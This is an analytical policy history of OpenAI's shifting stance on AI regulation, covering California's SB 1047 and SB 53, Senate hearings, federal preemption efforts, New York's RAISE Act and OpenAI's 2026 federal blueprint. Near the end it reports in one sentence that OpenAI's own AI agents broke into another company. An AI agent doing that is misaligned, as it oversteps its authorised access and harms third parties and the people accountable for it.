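Wiener responded the day he received the letter. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes his complaint that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". This was largely true, apart from the passages on the attorney general and the board. Silicon Republic reported that he also said OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", which was an overstatement. Kwon had praised the bill's purpose but had not said that companies could carry it out.

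Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He argued that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its privacy law, and its residents would have had no protection for their data. He thought that thorough model testing would help national security, and said the bill asked large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing".

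On 22 August William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on policy, made the same point more angrily in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly", and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by its lobbying (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*).

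They wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." They cited his Senate testimony and a private 2015 email in which he promised Musk to support all regulation. The email committed him to little, but the testimony is much stronger evidence because he gave it to Congress under oath.

They also argued that most of the bill's requirements matched voluntary commitments OpenAI had already made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. If the company meant to keep those promises, they said, a law requiring it to do so should add little burden, and its resistance raised doubts about how firm the promises were. They dismissed the threat of an exodus from California as contrived. Altman had said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe because of the AI Act, but it had stayed.

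In their argument about commitments, the former employees did not consider that a company may sincerely intend to test its models and still not want a court to decide, with hindsight and the power to award punitive damages, whether it tested them well enough. But Altman had asked for binding rules, whose purpose is to hold companies to more than their own intentions.

They also argued that whistleblowers needed protection because OpenAI had required departing employees to give up the right ever to criticise the company or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars. SB 1047 would have banned contract terms that stopped employees from telling the attorney general about concerns over critical harm.

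OpenAI replied that it strongly disagreed with how its critics had characterised its position, and repeated that it preferred federal policy to a patchwork of state laws, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. Its defence against the charge that it had reversed its position therefore depended on Altman having meant federal regulation all along.

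### Whether OpenAI had always meant federal rules

Altman asked for federal rules in 2023. In a later letter to Newsom, OpenAI said that it had "consistently argued" for federal guidelines, and the record supports that claim.

The record does not show that Altman wanted to keep the states out, since he never asked Congress to override their laws or suggested that they should wait for it. The Senate licensing framework of autumn 2023 gave state attorneys general a part in enforcement, which is close to the role Kwon later objected to. Altman's silence proves little by itself, because witnesses before Congress usually talk about federal law and nobody asked him about a state licence. It does mean that in August 2024 OpenAI was adding a condition to its support for regulation, one that ruled out the only bill close to passing.

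The condition would matter less if OpenAI had been pressing Congress for an equivalent. Kwon wrote that lawmakers had presented a series of bills "to regulate frontier AI models", and gave three examples that the company supported:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress.
- The CREATE AI Act would widen access to the computing power and other resources that AI research needs.
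- The National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers and teach students about AI.

As Kwon described them, none of the three bills regulated frontier models or placed legal obligations on their developers. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal efforts "woefully inadequate", saying they neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. The US AI Safety Institute was still a step towards outside testing, since OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed by early September to share models with it before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to block a model.

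Kwon also relied on Biden's executive order, which he said OpenAI had "signed on to" and described as including voluntary commitments. He conflated the order, which imposed a reporting requirement, with the companies' earlier voluntary promises. Trump ended that requirement five months after Kwon wrote.

Nothing suggested that Congress would soon pass a law as strong as SB 1047. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Congress had explicitly said it was unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation, citing an article about Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Scalise did not speak for all of Congress, but as majority leader he had a good deal of control over which bills came to a vote. The three bills that OpenAI supported were much less contentious than a licensing requirement, and none of them became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

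SB 1047 also stated that it would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it. If OpenAI expected a federal statute within a year or two, the bill would have been a temporary burden that Congress could remove. If it did not, its position amounted to preferring no binding rules for the foreseeable future. A defender could answer that temporary state laws tend to become permanent, and that other states might have copied California's law with variations. Both concerns are reasonable, but they are reasons to ask for a narrower bill or an expiry date, and OpenAI asked for neither.

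OpenAI's opposition weakens the idea that Altman was sincere in 2023 and changed his mind because of later events. The White House had not yet turned against regulation, and Kwon did not claim that the dangers had shrunk or that licensing had proved unworkable. He still described frontier regulation as necessary. The letter fits better with a company that supported regulation in principle but wanted to avoid being bound by it, although a sincere belief that only the federal government can handle weapons risks would also explain some of its wording.

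### The insiders' hearing in Washington

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The state Senate agreed to the final text the next day. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had cautiously supported the bill and that Musk had backed it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting it in early September.

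On 17 September, while Newsom was deciding, the US Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in 2023 heard from four people who had left AI companies or their boards (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). They were Saunders; Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's non-profit board until November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

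Blumenthal still put licensing first among the principles of the framework he had written with Hawley, the federal measure closest to what Altman had requested. A year after publishing the framework, they had no bill, and Blumenthal told the witnesses he hoped the text would be available "very, very shortly". He complained that technology companies always said "we're in favor of regulation, just not that regulation".

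Hawley read Toner a passage from Altman's 2023 testimony, in which Altman said that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and engaged outside experts before each release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's work could be described that way, but that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. She gave the example of GPT-4, which Microsoft had launched to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Saunders and Kokotajlo had listed the same incident among OpenAI's failures. On Toner's account, Microsoft had bypassed the board, which makes OpenAI look less reckless but doesn't make its internal safeguards look any stronger.

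Saunders said OpenAI often promised customers a release date and then fitted the safety work into the remaining time. He also described long periods in which he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. If he was right, SB 1047's requirements to protect model weights and have an outsider check that protection would have made OpenAI change its practices. He put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more. This was a personal guess, though he said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms.

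Toner said ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worried insiders was legal because so few rules existed. An employee who thought a model was dangerous would have to guess whether any statute applied. Toner had also heard people at several companies ask for outside rules to help them slow down. She thought China had become "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". Kwon had cited competition with China as a reason for federal rules.

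Harris, who was no ally of OpenAI, gave the best support for its argument that regulation should be federal. He had worked on bills in California, and he told Blumenthal that state agencies were much smaller than federal ones and that the state had a budget deficit. He said licensing, registration and liability would be very costly for a state to enforce, and that California could not achieve what the Senate framework proposed. This was a good argument that licensing had to be federal, but a weaker one against SB 1047, which did not require a licence and made developers pay for their own audits.

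Harris also tried to explain why companies that praised regulation fought individual bills. He had attached to his testimony a list of chief executives' calls for more regulation, and he suspected a "disconnect" between them and their lobbyists, who seemed intent on killing or weakening every AI bill. In California he had seen lobbyists persuade legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which made requirements optional. A disconnect cannot explain much of OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, however, because one of the company's most senior executives stated it in an official letter, and Altman did not disown it.

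### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to its threshold. He wrote that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, more specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

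Newsom's criticism of the threshold still holds in one respect, since California's regulators could not have lowered the $100 million line to cover cheaper models that make up for less training by reasoning at length. But a bill that covered those models would have burdened many more developers, and Newsom also wanted to avoid curtailing innovation. His complaint that the bill ignored how models are used resembles IBM's argument at the 2023 hearing, and has the same weakness when a model is dangerous regardless of the use its developer sells it for.

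Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected the company's main argument. To those who said that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, he replied, "I disagree." He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he would work with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford HAI, and other researchers on a scientific analysis of where frontier models were heading.

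Senator Scott Wiener thought Governor Newsom's criticisms of the bill contradicted each other, since Newsom had found that it both went too far and did not go far enough, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office. Wiener would have welcomed Newsom's views while there was still time to amend the text. He said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", given Congress's "continuing paralysis". That was a slight exaggeration, because Biden's reporting requirement still bound them. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described as much narrower than SB 1047.

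## OpenAI's case for federal preemption in 2025

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it asked California to leave frontier safety to the federal government, but it did not ask the federal government to preempt state laws. It made that request on 13 March 2025, under a new administration that wanted fewer rules. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had invited ideas for an AI Action Plan, and Lehane (2025) submitted the company's proposals, which put preemption first, ahead of export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

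### The offer to the White House

Lehane proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between the federal government and AI companies. The companies would keep officials informed about risks and new abilities and, where appropriate, give them access to models. In return they would get relief from state law. He cited a count of 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states since January and warned that this patchwork could bog down innovation.

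The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a reworked US AI Safety Institute, and companies would deal with it instead of many separate agencies. Officials could test models on secure federal premises, check foreign models for back doors, coordinate technical standards for national security risks and share classified intelligence about threats. Companies would join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". To attract them, the government would offer an easier path to federal contracts, safeguards for the information they shared and protection from liability, including preemption.

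It is unclear how much state law Lehane wanted to displace. The 781 bills included anything related to AI, but when he described the liability protection he mentioned only state rules on "frontier model security" and gave as his example SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. If he meant only those rules, OpenAI wanted protection from a kind of law that no state had yet passed. If he meant state AI laws in general, it also wanted relief from rules on subjects such as hiring and deepfakes, which it had told Wiener in 2024 were appropriate for states to regulate.

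Lehane offered the protection to "participating companies", so a developer that stayed out might still have had to obey state law. This makes the proposal a trade, which is easier to defend than a plain request for immunity, but he named nothing that participants would have to do in return, such as passing a test, publishing a safety plan or staying in the scheme. Elsewhere in the submission he said that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't", but he did not say who would hold them accountable.

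OpenAI proposed replacing state law with voluntary cooperation and standards that officials had not yet written. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research centre, told a reporter that the preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit", according to The Verge Today (2025). The reporter pointed out that OpenAI had suggested no national framework to replace the state laws. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025) also noted the absence of federal legislation on AI. Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the White House could not have granted the request on its own.

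### DeepSeek and the argument from China

Lehane based much of his case on competition with China, whose ruling party he described as determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and that anyone could download. Lehane rated R1 as at best equal to several American models, but he thought it mattered because it showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

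He listed US state AI laws among China's advantages, along with its power to direct money and energy at will. He wrote that some states were modelling their bills on European regulation, and that such laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so American developers would bear costs that their Chinese rivals avoided. Fortune (2025) noted how often OpenAI invoked China, and summarised the company's message as a warning that China would take the lead if OpenAI did not get its way.

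The enforcement argument has some merit. California's attorney general would struggle to make a laboratory in China publish a safety plan, and could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. But a federal agency would face the same difficulty. If uneven enforcement is a good reason to avoid a state law that requires safety plans and audits, it is a better reason to avoid a federal licence, which would delay American developers far more. Lehane did not explain why he applied the argument only to state laws.

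OpenAI still supported some government controls. In the same submission, Lehane proposed keeping a three-tier system of export controls that would shut China and its close allies out of American AI, and coordinating global bans on chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. He wanted binding restrictions on foreign competitors and customers but only voluntary arrangements for domestic developers.

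### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee almost exactly two years after he had called for AI licensing at an earlier Senate hearing. The other witnesses at the new hearing, called "Winning the AI Race", were Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Tech Policy Press published a lightly edited transcript.

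In 2023 senators had regretted their failure to regulate social media. The new chair, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, instead opened by praising Congress for leaving the early internet alone. He said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported testing regimes and official guidance. Altman, who had previously supported stronger measures, said Cruz had inspired him to put his script aside, and talked about learning to program in the attic of his childhood home in St Louis.

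Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, asked each witness to say yes or no to whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set AI standards. The other three said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later explained that he was nervous about setting standards too early. He wanted the industry to work them out first, and then a government body could make them official. In 2023 he had wanted an agency to enforce safety standards for every model above a threshold.

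Cruz then returned to the subject and said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. He called SB 1047 a "California DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the state department that registers cars, although the bill would not have required anyone to register a model before release. He asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race for AI" if America went "down the road of the EU" and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

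Cruz worded the question to get that answer. He described the approval process as heavy-handed, which few people would defend, and he asked about AI in general, whereas Altman had wanted licences only for the most capable models. Tech Policy Press overstated the reply when it summarised Altman as saying it would be disastrous to make developers vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about government approval, and nobody objected to companies testing their own products. The comparison with Europe was also imprecise, since the AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to wait for official approval.

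Even so, a licence is a form of prior approval. In 2023, Altman had said yes when Graham asked whether OpenAI's tools should need a licence, as a nuclear power plant does. He answered Cruz by talking about computing power, algorithms and training data, and said that America would lose influence if its companies could not build products that people wanted. He did not say that a narrow approval process for the most dangerous systems was a different matter.

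Minutes later, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He added that learning more about how the world works had left him "more afraid that it could go too far". This was the closest he came to explaining a change of mind. He may have sincerely changed his views, but he named no event, failed test or research that had caused the change, and OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 nine months earlier.

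Altman then said that people boarding an aeroplane do not think of doing the safety testing themselves, because they want to trust the plane. He meant that customers want products that are generally safe. But passengers can trust an airliner partly because a regulator must certify its design before it carries anyone. Air travel was also the first licensed industry that OpenAI cited to the Senate in 2023 as a precedent for AI.

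Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI had an in-joke about launching a great new feature that was "not available in the EU", because of the long process required there before a model's release. He said that being some months behind was extremely painful for users, but did not say which European rule caused the delays. Delay is a real drawback of prior approval, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal had set no limit on it.

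Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked Altman how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. He said it "would be quite bad" because he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of regulation. He preferred "one federal framework that is light touch", which the company could understand and which would let it move quickly.

Near the end of the hearing, Cruz asked all four witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on states issuing comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach with an even playing field "sounds great to me". He endorsed preemption in principle but not the learning period. The other witnesses agreed that the federal government should lead, and Smith said the areas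 it might lead on included product safety and pre-release reviews.

Altman was calmer about China than OpenAI had been in its submission. When Cruz asked how big a deal DeepSeek was, Altman said "not a huge deal". He said DeepSeek had made a good open model and an app that had briefly passed ChatGPT in downloads but did not look likely to replace it. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's use of DeepSeek as a main example in its case for preemption eight weeks earlier, although Lehane had also played down R1's abilities. Altman still described the American lead as "not a huge amount of time".

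Nobody at the hearing discussed the 2023 proposal point by point, so this section has to match its five elements to questions that the senators asked for other reasons.

| 2023 proposal | Altman on 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|
| A new federal agency licenses models above a threshold | Rejected: he called government prior approval "disastrous" and made no exception for the most capable models |
| The agency can revoke a licence | Nobody asked, and without a licence there would be nothing to revoke |
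| A model must pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment | Dropped as a legal duty: he described testing as something OpenAI already does |
| Independent experts audit models against safety standards | Dropped as a legal duty: he praised outside testers when asked about voluntary evaluations |
| Smaller developers face lighter rules | Nobody asked |

The fourth row depends on an exchange with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, who asked about independent evaluations by qualified experts that companies would arrange voluntarily. Altman called outside testers a "critical part" of OpenAI's process and said they had found many things to improve. He did not repeat his proposal to Kennedy that such testing be compulsory. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that regulation should be based on risk. Her bill with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, would set basic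 guardrails for the riskiest uses of AI, an approach closer to what IBM had recommended in 2023.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

Later that month the House of Representatives passed a learning period like the one Cruz had asked about. It was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republicans' budget bill. Republicans put it there because a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most legislation needs 60 votes to end debate.

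Under that route, the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Cruz therefore rewrote the measure as a condition on federal money. States would have had to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional funding from a programme that builds broadband networks, according to Inside Privacy. The text his committee released on 5 June added $500 million to the programme, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported. A state could in theory have kept its laws by giving up the additional funding. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided that the new version complied with the Byrd Rule.

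White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the pause, and it was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents of the pause included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy.

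Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to keep state laws on children's safety and privacy, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have halved the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of state law, but she then abandoned it. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said the language could still let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress could not block the states until it had passed protections of its own. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt an amendment she sponsored with Cantwell to remove the moratorium.

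The 99-1 vote overstated the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to strike the measure after his deal collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill that day by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie, so Republican leaders could not risk a fight over one clause. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let Congress work on a new federal framework. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for technology, promised to keep trying for preemption.

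Altman had offered only lukewarm support for the moratorium. It had no conditions, while OpenAI's March proposal offered companies relief from state rules in return for cooperating with federal testers. But both would have removed state duties without replacing them with federal ones, which was the reason Blackburn gave for opposing the moratorium.

### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

While Congress argued, Wiener was steering his second bill, SB 53, through the California legislature. He based it on a June 2025 report by a group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Chayes and former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. The report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, on the principle of "trust but verify".

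The bill kept the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaced the $100 million training-cost threshold with one based on revenue. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce that risk, whether they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased model weights. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

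The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". It omits two rules from SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Under SB 53, a developer decides how much to promise, but it has to explain its approach publicly and then follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not.

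SB 53's rules on incident reporting are also weaker. Under SB 1047, a company would have had 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights. Under SB 53 it has 15 days, and a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The deadline is 24 hours if the company finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to be subject to all of its duties. Under SB 1047, a first penalty for the imagined developer that spent $300 million on computing could have reached $30 million. SB 53 is tougher in one respect, since the state can fine a company for failing to publish a document even if no harm has occurred or is imminent.

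Legislators made several of these concessions late, to answer the bill's opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, although Newsom's experts had emphasised independent evaluation. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers are not covered as employees are. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. The state's technology department may only recommend changes to the legislature.

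SB 53 does not require any of Altman's first four elements: licenses for models, a power to revoke permission, tests that models must pass, or outside audits. It does treat smaller developers more lightly, and is more generous to them than he had suggested.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI wrote to the governor on 11 August 2025, before the last round of cuts. In its letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name or ask for a veto. OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, since it had just announced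 that it would sign the European code and already had an arrangement with CAISI.

These routes differ considerably in strength. Companies sign the European code by choice, but it is a way of complying with the AI Act, a binding law enforced by a regulator. An agreement with CAISI is entirely voluntary, and a developer could have satisfied California law with a contract it had helped to write. The agreement Lehane described covered evaluations of national security capabilities and would not have required OpenAI to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers or report accidents to the state.

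OpenAI's August recommendation of a European code as a substitute for California's own rules also conflicts with its earlier statements. In March, Lehane had told the White House that state bills modelled on European regulation gave China an advantage, and in May, Altman had told senators that he did not want to live in Europe. OpenAI may have preferred one familiar set of duties to two overlapping ones, which is reasonable, but that preference undermines the claim that such duties would cripple American developers.

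Lehane also asked the state to exempt small developers from requirements that larger companies could more easily meet. He warned against a repeat of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that has made housing much harder to build. In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote of compliance costs, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." SB 53 already confined its main duties to large companies with frontier models, and the September amendments exempted more of these companies.

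Accounts of OpenAI's stance on the bill conflict. Government Technology named OpenAI and Meta among its largest and most vocal opponents, but Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* cited Politico's report that neither company had publicly opposed it. The Assembly committee's list of registered opponents includes trade associations but not OpenAI. Both descriptions may have circulated because OpenAI's letter proposed terms that would have exempted the company from most of the bill, without asking the legislature to reject it.

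Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact a comprehensive AI policy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had not endorsed the bill but was now "pleased" that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

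The law lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules, provided that it is at least as strict and aims to limit catastrophic risk. This resembles what OpenAI had requested, except that a company's private agreement does not qualify. By 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law.

### New York's RAISE Act and the December order

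New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It required safety frameworks, protected employees and contractors who acted as whistleblowers, and gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The California committee, which compared the two bills, listed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

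Governor Kathy Hochul did not accept those terms. City & State (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, and the legislature agreed to rewrite its bill on that model, with a few changes to strengthen it. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) explains that New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed "chapter amendments". Hochul signed the Act on 19 December, and the amending bill followed on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The agreement kept the 72-hour deadline and created a state office to receive reports. Eden, a lawyer, expected the Act to take effect on 1 January 2027.

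OpenAI supported the result. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times that similar laws in two large state economies were good for AI policy overall, though OpenAI still preferred a single national standard. Its reaction suggests that it worried mainly about state rules that differed or were strict, rather than about state rules as such. New York had addressed both concerns by copying a law that legislators had already weakened.

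President Trump had tried to discourage such laws eight days before Hochul signed. His order of 11 December, printed in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it federal policy to have a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. The order worked through lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example for interfering with commerce between states.
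- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to withhold part of the remaining broadband money from states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that preempted state AI laws, but not those on child safety or the state's own use of AI, among other exceptions.

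The broadband condition was much like the one the Senate had struck out in July. The only state law Trump named was a Colorado statute against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false answers. But SB 53, which makes companies publish risk assessments, could fall under another of the order's targets, rules that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026) point out in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that Hochul signed New York's disclosure requirements despite this order. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described California and New York as setting the country's de facto rules for frontier companies while Congress struggled to agree on its own.

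### Conflicting duties, small firms and national security

The best argument for preemption is that a developer releases one model to the whole country, so if two states demand different things of the model itself, the stricter state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Trump's complaint about Colorado is an example of this argument. If a state requires a model to adjust its answers, the model's answers to users elsewhere change too, unless the developer pays to treat that state's users separately.

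Duties to report and publish cause less trouble, because a company can usually satisfy both laws by meeting the stricter one. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The burden is that, during an emergency, its lawyers must decide whether the event meets each statute's definition of a safety incident and send different forms to different offices. This is a nuisance with two similar laws, but with 50 different ones it could slow the response to the emergency, which is the problem Altman described to Lummis.

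State AI laws conflicted little in 2025, though a company could reasonably worry about the trend. The number of state bills that OpenAI cited rose from 781 in March to about 1,000 in August, but most bills never pass. In July, Reason put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100, and those covered AI of every sort. By the end of the year, the two best-known frontier safety laws closely resembled each other.

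Small firms have the strongest claim to relief where laws cover ordinary uses of AI. A start-up that sells hiring software in 30 states may need legal advice in each, and a smaller company does not pay less for it. OpenAI is right that a large company can bear this more easily. But this is a weak argument for preempting frontier safety rules, which OpenAI singled out in March. SB 1047 exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train, and SB 53 places few requirements on companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Congress could protect start-ups by preempting state rules only for small developers, leaving them in place for OpenAI.

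National security is OpenAI's most persuasive argument for preemption. Lehane repeated Kwon's argument from the year before, writing in August that federal bodies can do kinds of safety testing "that a state simply cannot do", because they have sensitive information and specialist staff. California sends its incident reports to an office that mainly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. A federal agency could also share information with allies and the intelligence services. For these reasons, most people on both sides of the debate would prefer a federal regime. Anthropic said so even as it supported SB 53, but it told California's legislators that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

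Each of these arguments supports a federal rule, but in 2025 there was no federal rule to replace the state laws. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement in January, and CAISI could test only the models that companies chose to share. The December order itself referred to acting "until such a national standard exists". If Congress had preempted state frontier laws that year on the terms of either OpenAI's submission or the moratorium, developers would have had no legal duty to assess models for catastrophic risk, report accidents or keep their own safety promises, except under general laws such as those on negligence and fraud.

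A pause on state AI laws seems at least as likely to have discouraged Congress from acting as to have pushed it to act. Defenders of preemption can argue that legislators would have had to act because they could no longer leave the matter to the states. But companies that already had relief from state laws would have had less reason to press for a federal law, and their support is often what gets such a law passed. Altman's 2023 proposal would have avoided this problem, because Congress could have replaced state rules with a federal licence.

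California's SB 53 showed on a small scale how this could work. It stops the state's cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models, so the legislature accepted the complaint about patchworks within California, but it imposed a statewide rule in the same statute. The law also allows a federal standard to replace its reporting duties if that standard is at least as strict.

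## OpenAI's calls for binding rules in 2026

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules, after offering the federal government voluntary cooperation in 2025 in return for relief from state AI laws. Its blueprint for a federal framework said that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules for frontier AI. In March 2025 Lehane had also asked for protection from liability in return for cooperation, but the company now opposed "blanket safe harbors" and accepted that developers should answer for severe harms.

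OpenAI published the blueprint seven weeks before it disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into another company. The incident therefore cannot explain OpenAI's turn to binding rules, but it does explain several demands that OpenAI added in August and September.

### What the June blueprint would require

Under the blueprint, developers would have to test their models for severe risks, reduce those risks and explain why any remaining risks were acceptable. OpenAI's list of risks includes hacking, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Developers would also have to publish a safety framework and reports on how they applied it, protect unreleased weights from thieves and insiders, report critical safety incidents and not punish whistleblowers. The largest developers would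 have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

Most of these duties came from laws that already applied to OpenAI or soon would. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act covered publication and incident reports, and SB 315, which the Illinois legislature had just passed, added outside audits. The blueprint's main additions concerned CAISI, the federal testing body, which had no permanent basis in statute.

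OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, and eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. CAISI could not block the release or delay it past a statutory deadline. OpenAI did not specify how long that deadline should be or how capable a model must be to need an evaluation.

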